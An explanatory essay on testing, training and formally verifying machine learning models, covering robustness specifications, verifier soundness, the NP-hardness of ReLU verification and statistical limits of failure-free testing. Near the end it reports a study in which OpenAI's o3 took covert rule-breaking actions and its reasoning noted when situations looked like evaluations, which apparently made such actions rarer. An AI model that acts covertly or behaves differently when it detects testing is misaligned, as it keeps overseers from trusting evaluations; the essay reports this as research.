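# Testing, Training and Verification of Machine Learning Systems, and the Limits of Testing Alone

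## What it means for a learned model to be correct, and three ways to check it

A machine learning system is a computer program that takes most of its behaviour from data. Programmers choose the general form of the computation and a procedure for fitting it to examples, but nobody writes down the rule that the finished program follows. Such programs make mistakes, and an engineer has three broad ways to deal with them. She can test the program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. She can train it towards a stated requirement, so that the fitting procedure penalises breaches of the requirement along with ordinary errors. Or she can verify it by proving mathematically that it meets the requirement on every input in some set, including untested inputs.

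### The network and its test score

Most research on the subject concerns neural networks, which use simple arithmetic. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes a network as layers of connected units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU layer turns a list of numbers x into max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label, and the highest score determines the label.

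Before training, the weights are arbitrary. The developer collects examples with known answers and sets some aside as a test set. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights step by step until the average error on the remaining examples, the training set, is small. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and the network is a mathematical function f that anyone with the weights could write out as a formula.

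The developer then runs f on the test set. With M test examples x₁, …, x_M and right answers y₁, …, y_M, the test accuracy is the number of examples for which f(x_j) = y_j, divided by M. Developers keep these examples out of training because a network can score well on its training set merely by fitting the peculiarities of that set. Test accuracy is useful, but it is an average over a sample. A network that classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly has an accuracy of 99 per cent whether its hundred errors are harmless or disastrous, and applying that figure to other images requires a statistical argument.

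### Specifications and counterexamples

To call an output wrong one needs a standard. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, take theirs from programming: a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, that is, with what the system is supposed to do. A specification in the strict sense has this form:

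*For every input x in the set S, the output f(x) has property P.*

S is the input set. A counterexample is an input in S whose output lacks P. A single counterexample refutes the specification, while good behaviour on any number of inputs short of the whole of S leaves it open. (A test set with its answers is a specification too, though a thin one: S is then a finite list of examples, and P requires the output to match the recorded answer.)

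The specification that researchers have studied most concerns small changes to an image. It starts from a photograph x₀ that the network labels correctly. S contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel, and P requires the label to stay the same. This property is usually called local robustness, and ε (epsilon), the most by which any single input value may change, is called the perturbation radius. The specification is attractive because nobody has to define what the photograph shows, only require its neighbours to have the same label. This is also why the network must label x₀ correctly. Otherwise, a network that gave x₀ and all its neighbours the same wrong label would satisfy the specification.

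For a safety limit on a controller, S can be a whole region of situations that the engineer states as ranges, with no recorded example at its centre. Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration from the car's own speed, the gap to the car in front and that car's speed. S might contain every combination in which the gap is under ten metres and the car in front is slower, and P might be that the commanded acceleration is never positive.

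Monotonicity is the third case. Suppose a network estimates a lorry's braking distance from its load, its speed and the road surface. With speed and surface fixed, a greater load should never lower the estimate, so f(x′) must be at least f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a greater load. This property compares two runs of the network, so it fits the general form only if we treat the pair (x, x′) as the input.

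That complication affected VNN-LIB, the common language in which researchers write specifications so that different verification programs can read the same file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version assumed one network with one input and one output. Anyone checking a property over two runs first had to merge copies of the network into a larger model, and so verified a different model from the one that would be used. The new version lets one file declare several networks and state that two of them are the same. The field's annual competition in 2026 included fifty monotonicity problems on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

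Each of these files describes a counterexample. It contains the constraints that define S, followed by the negation of P, which a newcomer may find backwards. For example, Roy and colleagues print a simple query to check that the first output is always greater than the second. The query sets bounds on ten input values and requires the first output to be no greater than the second. If a verification program shows that no input satisfies all the constraints, the specification holds. If it finds an input that does, that input is a counterexample.

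### Average and worst case

A model can perform well on average without behaving well on every input in a set, as an example from Kohli and colleagues shows. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99 per cent confidence. When carefully calculated noise, too faint for a person to notice, is added, the classifier labels the photograph "race car", again with more than 99 per cent confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078, which is about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The altered picture is a counterexample to local robustness for ε = 0.0078.

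Finding a mislabelled altered picture does not change the classifier's test accuracy, because the picture was not in the test set. A random draw of photographs would almost never contain anything like it. In principle, a network could have an average accuracy of 99 per cent on its test images even if every one of them had a mislabelled variant within the allowed distance ε. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts an image only if the network labels every allowed variant of it correctly, would then be zero. This is plausible, since Kohli and colleagues report that many models that looked robust under weak attacks had almost zero accuracy under stronger ones.

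A model can also fail badly without an attacker. The same article describes agents (programs that choose actions) whose task was to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze. They matched human performance on average, but a deliberate search for hard mazes found some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents failed to find the goal. These mazes contained no added noise, and random sampling had almost never produced one.

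Whether average performance is a good enough measure of a model depends on its use. It is probably enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs. But Kohli and colleagues hold that even very small probabilities of failure are unacceptable in autonomous systems where one mistake may have large consequences, so average performance is the wrong measure for those systems.

### Test, train, prove

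The article sets the field three tasks, and the result of each has a different logical form.

The first task, adversarial testing, is to test efficiently whether a model is consistent with its specification by searching for the worst inputs instead of drawing them at random. A successful search shows that a failure exists, meaning that there is an x in S for which P does not hold. This evidence is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run the network on x again. The competition organisers, Ladner and colleagues, use this check when two verification programs disagree. They require the program that reports a violation to supply an input, run the network on it, and accept the report only if the input is a valid counterexample. A search that finds no failure does not show that P holds throughout S, because P may still fail on inputs the search missed.

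The second task is to train models that are consistent with a specification as well as with the data. The developer can then say that training has made failures less likely, but not which inputs the finished network will handle correctly. Measuring how much less likely failures have become requires testing or verifying the network. Some training procedures minimise an upper limit on the worst possible error, calculated by passing ranges of values through the layers instead of single values. Even then, any guarantee comes from running that calculation on the finished weights.

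The third task, usually called formal verification, is to prove that a model is consistent with its specification. A proof supports the statement "no failure exists in S". It covers every input in S, including those nobody has tried, which testing on a sample cannot do, but it covers nothing outside S. For example, a proof about the neighbours of one sloth photograph does not cover a different sloth photograph outside that set.

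"A failure exists" and "no failure exists in S" contradict each other, so for a given network and specification exactly one of them is true. The hard part is finding out which, and two terms describe how well a verification program does it. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proven. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property one way or the other. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods and completeness as something that designers may give up. (They add that many verifiers are sound only for exact arithmetic, whereas computers round.)

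A verification method can be sound without being useful. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. The method that Kohli and colleagues propose is sound but incomplete, and it is more useful because it can prove some properties. It calculates an upper limit on how badly the network could violate the property. If the limit rules out any violation, the property is proved. If the limit is too loose, the property may still be true, but the method cannot determine whether it is. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, is also incomplete. It looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with calculated bounds, and returns "unknown" when neither works.

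Another entry, SobolBox, gives unsound "no violation" answers because it estimates the range of a network's outputs from points it has sampled and refined. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox can miss a violation just outside its estimate. Its own description calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The scoring rules reflect how seriously the field takes soundness. A right answer in either direction earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150, so one false proof cancels fifteen correct results.

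### An older argument about software

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing works very well "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". He reasoned that anyone who treats a mechanism as a black box can be sure it works only by trying every possible input. When that is infeasible, they have to look inside and use the mechanism's structure to argue that if certain cases work, the rest must work too. According to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Dijkstra also discussed an exception. If a function has only a small, finite set of inputs, trying them all proves it correct.

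In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Dijkstra also advised programmers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than looking for a proof afterwards, and to choose a structure that makes the proof manageable. Training towards a specification is perhaps the closest equivalent in machine learning. The likeness is limited, though, because Dijkstra expected programmers to understand every part of what they wrote, and nobody gains that understanding when an optimisation procedure sets millions of weights. Kohli and colleagues say the established methods are so hard to adapt because learned models are large and lack structure.

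Machine learning researchers began to take the distinction between testing and verification seriously once they saw how easily small perturbations fooled their models. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot defined testing as evaluating a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing reasons to believe that it will behave properly in a very wide variety of situations. They treated the choice of which inputs to check as a separate question, since a check can cover only naturally occurring inputs or also the unusual ones an attacker might construct. They argued that security requires verification that covers the unusual inputs too, but wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." That is no longer entirely true. Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 competition, whose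 3,618 problems involved networks of up to 138 million parameters, although a problem's inclusion does not mean that any verifier solved it.

The broader goal is "verified AI", which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define as AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. They warn that none of these inputs is straightforward to supply for an AI-based system. For example, an autonomous car has a module that distinguishes people from other objects, but there is no obvious formula for "person" to check it against. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example by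 requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. Checking local robustness also avoids the need to define "person", but it captures only a small part of what anyone means by recognising a pedestrian.

Someone deciding whether a learned model should go into a car or an aircraft will have several kinds of evidence: a test score, a record of attacks that failed, an account of how the developers trained the model, and perhaps a proof over some set of inputs. She needs to know what each kind of evidence lets her conclude about how the system will behave in use, because the inputs covered by a test or proof may match those the system receives in use closely or hardly at all.

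## Why all possible inputs cannot be tried

The best test would try every input, and as Dijkstra noted, it would amount to a proof. But the input set S is too large for this, and its size is easy to calculate for images and text.

### Counting images

Take a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled images that researchers often use. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Let the perturbation radius ε be 2/255, or two brightness levels, about as much as it took to turn the sloth into a race car. Each value can then fall by two levels or one, stay as it is, or rise by one or two. That makes five options, or slightly fewer for a value near the end of the scale. The options multiply, so the number of images around this one photograph is up to

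5 × 5 × … × 5 (3,072 times) = 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷.

A computer that had run the network a billion times a second since the universe began, about 13.8 billion years ago, would have finished roughly 4 × 10²⁶ runs by now. That is enough to try every combination of changes to 38 of the 3,072 values, or fewer than thirteen pixels. A computer a trillion times faster could have done the same for 55 values. Halving the radius to one brightness level still leaves 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

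These figures count only images that a file can store. Specifications usually let each value be any real number within the allowed range, which makes S infinite. Kohli and colleagues were referring to infinitesimal changes of this kind when they called enumeration intractable because of the "astronomical number of choices".

### Counting sentences

Text can be more manageable, because a specification can limit how many words or letters change. Suppose a text has 50 positions that may change and three alternatives for each. There are C(50, k) × 3ᵏ variants with exactly k changes, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 50 positions and 3ᵏ is the number of ways to fill them. Counting the original, there are 1 + 150 = 151 variants with at most one change. Allowing two changes adds 1,225 × 9 = 11,025, for a total of 11,176, and allowing three adds 19,600 × 27 = 529,200, for a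 total of 540,376. A tester could run all of those. But if all 50 positions may change, there are 4⁵⁰ variants, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion runs a second would need about 2,900 times the age of the universe to test them all.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this kind of exhaustive check on real text. They trained small networks on two collections: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), whose sentences come from film reviews and carry a positive or negative label, and AG News, whose articles carry a topic label. The specification required the label to stay the same when someone replaced a few words with synonyms, or mistyped a few characters by hitting a neighbouring key. For each setting Huang and colleagues give the largest number of variants that any text in the test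 set had:

| Texts and type of change | Up to 1 change | Up to 2 changes | Up to 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typing errors | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typing errors | 722 | 260,282 | not given |

Exhaustive checking takes one run of the network for each variant. The rows for typing errors fit the formula above with one alternative per character. The SST figures match a text with 205 changeable characters, where two errors give 1 + 205 + 20,910 = 21,116 variants. By the same formula, the missing AG News figure would be about 62 million. Huang and colleagues found exhaustive checking infeasible in that case, and on SST for four or more typing errors or six or more synonyms.

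Interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs, took two runs per text however many changes were allowed. On a network trained with IBP in mind, it verified about as many texts as the exhaustive check did. On networks trained in other ways, its ranges were usually too wide to verify anything.

The exhaustive check took a lot of computation, but where it was possible it gave the true answer, which could be used to judge tests that needed less. One of the reviews reads "you 've seen them a million times". It has 26 letters, so there are 2,951 ways to mistype between one and three of them. HotFlip, a heuristic search for damaging substitutions, found none that changed the classifier's label. Trying all 2,951 showed that typing "sern" for "seen" was enough to change the label from negative to positive.

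The same thing happened across the whole test set. Huang and colleagues trained one network on HotFlip's attacks. When HotFlip then attacked it with up to three typing errors per sentence, the network still labelled 74.9 per cent of the SST sentences correctly, but only 25.8 per cent kept the right label under every possible combination of errors. With synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, the two figures were much closer, at 76.8 and 74.6 per cent. HotFlip therefore overstated robustness more when there were more variants to search. The network trained with IBP scored 73.1 per cent against typing errors on both measures, but it was somewhat less accurate on unaltered sentences (74.2 per cent, against 79.0 for the network trained on attacks).

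### Where enumeration works

Trying every possible input works only for small discrete sets. A function of one 32-bit number has 2³² possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, and a computer can try them all in 72 minutes at a million runs a second. A function of two such numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all would take 585 years even at a billion runs a second.

A neural network controller that reads five sensors, each as a 32-bit number, has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. An engineer might instead test a grid with a hundred values per sensor. Testing those ten billion points is feasible, but it doesn't check the inputs between them. To cover those inputs as well, she would need a proven limit on how fast the output can change, which requires analyzing the network's internals.

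### Counting on/off patterns instead

A better approach is to enumerate the on/off patterns of the network's neurons instead of its inputs. Each ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes its value along unchanged, or off, when it outputs zero. For a fixed pattern, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a linear function of its input. The inputs that produce that pattern form a region with flat sides. Linear programming, a standard and fast method for solving systems of linear constraints, can then determine whether the region contains a counterexample, at least when the specification is linear. Each check covers infinitely many inputs, and the number of patterns is finite.

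*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name, notes that verifying a network with n ReLUs can split into 2ⁿ subproblems. The paper's test networks, prototypes for aircraft collision avoidance, had 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subproblems. The paper adds that this exponential growth occurs in practice as well as in theory, so simply splitting the problem this way works only for very small networks.

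Still, 2³⁰⁰ is an overestimate for a network with few inputs, because most of the patterns cannot occur. In a network with one input and a single layer of 300 ReLUs, each neuron switches at no more than one value of the input, so the network passes through at most 301 patterns as the input increases. With five inputs, as in the collision-avoidance networks, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and 300 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most C(300, 0) + C(300, 1) + … + C(300, 5) regions, about 2 × 10¹⁰.

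Adding layers undoes much of this reduction. Earlier layers transform the input nonlinearly, so a neuron in a later layer can switch on and off many times as the input moves in a straight line. If the 300 neurons form six layers of fifty, each layer can cut every region that reaches it into about 2.4 million pieces, and the upper limit for the whole network rises to roughly 2 × 10³⁸. A real network may have far fewer regions, but this is not guaranteed. In an image classifier, any layer with no more neurons than the image has values may be able to produce every on-off pattern, so the argument does not lower the count for that layer.

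A small input set helps more. If S contains only the close neighbours of one photograph, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout S, so only the remaining s neurons need splitting, which gives at most 2ˢ patterns. With s = 20 that is about a million, which is easy to check, but with s = 100 it is about 10³⁰.

### Why no fast general method is known

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a strong reason to doubt that any algorithm will avoid listing cases for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if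 every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for them all, and decades of work on scheduling, routing and logic have not produced one.

Their argument translates a problem in logic, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by "or". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

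(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes the logic as follows:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise.
- "and" becomes the sum of the clause values.

The output y equals 3 exactly when all three clauses are true. For example, if only X₁ and X₂ are true, y = 3. If only X₀ and X₂ are true, the second clause fails and y = 2. Suppose the specification requires that y never equals 3. A counterexample is then a solution of the formula, and a proof of the specification shows that the formula has no solution. A fast complete verifier would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

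There is a catch, which is that a network accepts fractions. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, the ReLU returns 0, and every clause counts as true, even in a formula that has no solution. The translation therefore needs an extra part that rejects every input value except 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) for some very small t, and required the result to lie between 0 and t. Sälzer and Lange showed that this rejects nothing, since every x from 0 to 1 passes, including ½. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a different way in a later version of their paper.)

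Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the claim, that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network on it. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they had not shown that it can always be written in few enough digits to count as short. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern as the certificate instead. Given the right pattern, linear programming finds a counterexample quickly, and a standard theorem guarantees that one with few enough digits exists.

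The conclusion holds after both corrections, and the second also shows that the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs. If their number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. A photograph's 10²¹⁴⁷ neighbours are too many to try one at a time, but their number does not by itself make a proof hard.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains as hard even for simple networks with one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, 2n + m ReLUs are enough, which is eleven for the formula above. They showed separately that the problem stays hard when all weights and constants come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

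None of this proves that verification must take exponential time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) states that for some families of networks any complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case, but its argument covers only verifiers that inspect the linear pieces of the network one by one. An argument that covered every possible algorithm would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. The hardness result also does not apply to incomplete verifiers, which can be both sound and fast because they may return "unknown".

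### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the proof uses networks built to encode logic formulas. A network trained to recognise photographs may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case but found its performance reasonable in practice. The program considers a ReLU's active and inactive states separately only when it has to. In their experiments it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

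Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used the hardness proof to build the SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 verification competition. It consists of a hundred random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, that Manino turned into networks with one hidden layer. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, so the largest possible network has 700 ReLUs. Manino knows the right answer for each formula, so a verifier that gives a wrong one must contain a bug. The benchmark tests correctness more than speed, and programs designed for 3-SAT have little trouble with random formulas of this size.

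Another benchmark in the same competition gives better evidence about typical cases. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University set out to determine whether each of six image classifiers was locally robust on each of 10,000 test images. He gave α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the competition, up to 1,000 seconds for each of the 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, just under 5 per cent.

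One of these classifiers worked on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, the case with up to 10²¹⁴⁷ variants per photograph. For 6,604 of the 10,000 images, the verifier proved that the classifier gives the right label to every variant. It timed out on 658 images, and on 1,433 when run on a wider version of the same network that was slightly more accurate on unaltered images. The verifier would probably leave more cases undecided on networks trained only for accuracy, because Kaulen had trained all six classifiers in a way that makes such proofs easier.

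## What a passed test on samples supports

A tester who can neither try every input nor obtain a proof can still run the model on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. Her conclusion depends on how many inputs she tried and how she chose them, not on how many are possible. It also depends on some facts about the model and its use that the count cannot confirm.

### The 3/N bound

Suppose a model in use fails on each input with unknown probability p. A tester draws N inputs independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and the model passes every test. It passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all N with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

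If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The tester therefore rules out every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value she cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/N.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If people use the model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to about 300,000 times a day. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but 10,000 tests can't show that.

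The 95 per cent describes the method, which has less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean run if the true rate is above the limit. Saying that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit is a different claim, and would require an opinion about the rate before the test. The guarantee also fails if the tester chooses what to report after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests twenty models that all fail at a rate of exactly 3/N. The chance that at least one has a clean run is 64 per cent, so a developer who releases that model because it passed cannot claim 95 per cent confidence in it.

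Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the limit on the failure rate. The limit is 4.6/N at 99 per cent confidence and 6.9/N at 99.9 per cent, whereas a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. A single failure among the N tests raises the 95 per cent limit to about 4.7/N.

A low rate can also go with a huge number of counterexamples. If a tester draws 10,000 of the roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ close neighbours of a small photograph and all of them pass, the network may still get about 10²¹⁴³ wrong. (The same kind of sampling error affects certified accuracy, since the test images are themselves a sample.)

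### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers who build aircraft need much lower rates than 3 in 10,000. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is probably fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion hours, though it formally excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/N rule, showing that one system meets the requirement takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years.

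Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software doesn't wear out and is, in a sense, simply correct or incorrect, so it isn't obvious what a failure rate would mean for it or for a network with fixed weights. Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness to the inputs. If each input has probability p of triggering a fault, the system fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A flight controller that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to 10⁻⁹, p can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

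Such a system would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it failed. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for one failure, which is the least that would allow her to estimate the rate:

| Copies under test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that these systems cost so much that a test can rarely use more than ten copies.

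The number of inputs the system handles in each hour of use makes this infeasible. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 1.32 years. An emergency system that seldom has to act may therefore be testable to a very low failure rate per hour. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, which cancels much of the reduction in testing time.

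Finding and repairing faults during the test does not help enough either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Later bugs take longer to find because they cause failures less often. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the test records of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

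In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the American road death rate for 2013, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a test of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Passing would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and a car ten times safer than the benchmark would still have about a one in four chance of causing at least one death and failing the test.

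### What prior evidence can add

The 3/N bound leaves out what the tester knew before the test. She may know that the design is simple, that the same team has built reliable systems before, or that an earlier version ran for years. With Bayesian statistics, she can use this evidence to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as results come in.

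Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach. In the simplest version of their model, after t hours of testing without failure, the probability of surviving another u hours is

(h + t) / (h + t + u),

where h is the number of clean hours that the prior evidence is worth. With no prior evidence h is zero, and 1,000 clean hours give only even odds of another 1,000. For a 95 per cent chance of no failure, the tester can look ahead just 53 hours.

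The formula also shows how much the prior has to contribute. The median time to failure, which the system has an even chance of exceeding, is h + t. Suppose the requirement is a median of a million hours and the tester can test for only 1,000. Then h must be 999,000, so she must be almost convinced that the system meets the requirement before she starts testing.

Such a prior is hard to justify. If all n earlier products succeeded, and there is again no other evidence, the next one has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes that is about 92 per cent, which is encouraging but far from certain. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, so even this figure may be too generous. They conclude that a good track record and a long test without failures together give more confidence than either alone,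 but not dramatically more.

A later method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks less of the assessor. She states only what she can defend, for example that she is 75 per cent sure the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives her the least confidence. Let q be her starting confidence, g the goal she thinks the developers have probably met, and r the looser limit she has to demonstrate. After n independent clean tests, her confidence that the failure probability is below r is at least

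q(1 − g)ⁿ / [q(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ].

With q = 0.75, g = 10⁻⁵ and r = 10⁻⁴, she needs about 20,500 clean tests to reach 95 per cent. The 3/N rule would require 30,000. If she could defend a starting confidence of 90 per cent, 8,300 would be enough. So defensible prior evidence can save a lot of testing when the target is modest.

Salako and Zhao examined what happens if she also suspects that the test results are linked, so that one success makes the next more likely. As clean tests accumulate, her confidence rises, peaks and then falls. The fall makes sense when one compares two explanations of a very long clean run. One is a good system with independent results. It has a small chance of failing each test, so a long enough clean run becomes unlikely. The other is a worse system that passes every test once it has passed the first, so a longer clean run doesn't count against this explanation.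 This could happen if the tests are too easy or the checking procedure misses failures.

Systems simple enough that they may have no faults are an exception. The assessor's confidence in such a system never falls as clean tests accumulate, but it does level off. If she starts out 70 per cent sure that the system is perfect and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the results are linked, she cannot be guaranteed more than about 87.5 per cent confidence, however many clean tests she runs. Salako and Zhao do not think this exception can apply to driverless cars, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

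### From the test to use

Any inference from a test to behaviour in use depends on five premises that the test itself cannot establish, and each of them can fail.

The test inputs have to resemble the real ones in kind and in how often each kind occurs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Attackers are the extreme case, because they deliberately send inputs like the altered sloth photograph.

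The tests also have to be independent. Salako and Zhao give the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Clean results can also cluster. Ten thousand camera frames recorded at ten a second cover less than seventeen minutes of driving. If the sun was behind the car throughout, they contain hardly any evidence about driving into low sun, so treating them as 10,000 independent tests would be badly misleading.

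A person or program must correctly judge which outputs are failures. If the judge misses a random half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N. If it misses every failure of one kind, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. Judges also mark correct outputs as failures. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers used to compare language models, and it marks each solution by running test cases. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, which violates the first premise too.

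Keyword judges are even cruder. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) counted a reply about making an explosive as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. One reply the paper lists as harmful wrongly gives nitroglycerin, under another name, as an ingredient of nitroglycerin.

A test result holds only if the system does not change after the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. They mention that American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers traced that outage to a recent software update. Retraining a network can alter every weight at once, so the new network needs a new test unless someone can show that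 the old results still apply.

Finally, the system has to behave in the test as it would in use. For most software this adds little to the first premise, but a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied a training method meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that the rate of such covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like an evaluation. Further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. More tests of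 the same kind would measure the 0.4 per cent rate more precisely but would not show whether it holds in ordinary use.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Language models complicate testing further because their output is usually random. They produce text in small units called tokens, each drawn from a probability distribution, so the same query can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. A single run shows only whether that one answer was harmful, so researchers can learn more by estimating the probability of a harmful answer.

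In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow in a fairly regular way as the set grows, so one can extrapolate from a small test to a larger deployment.

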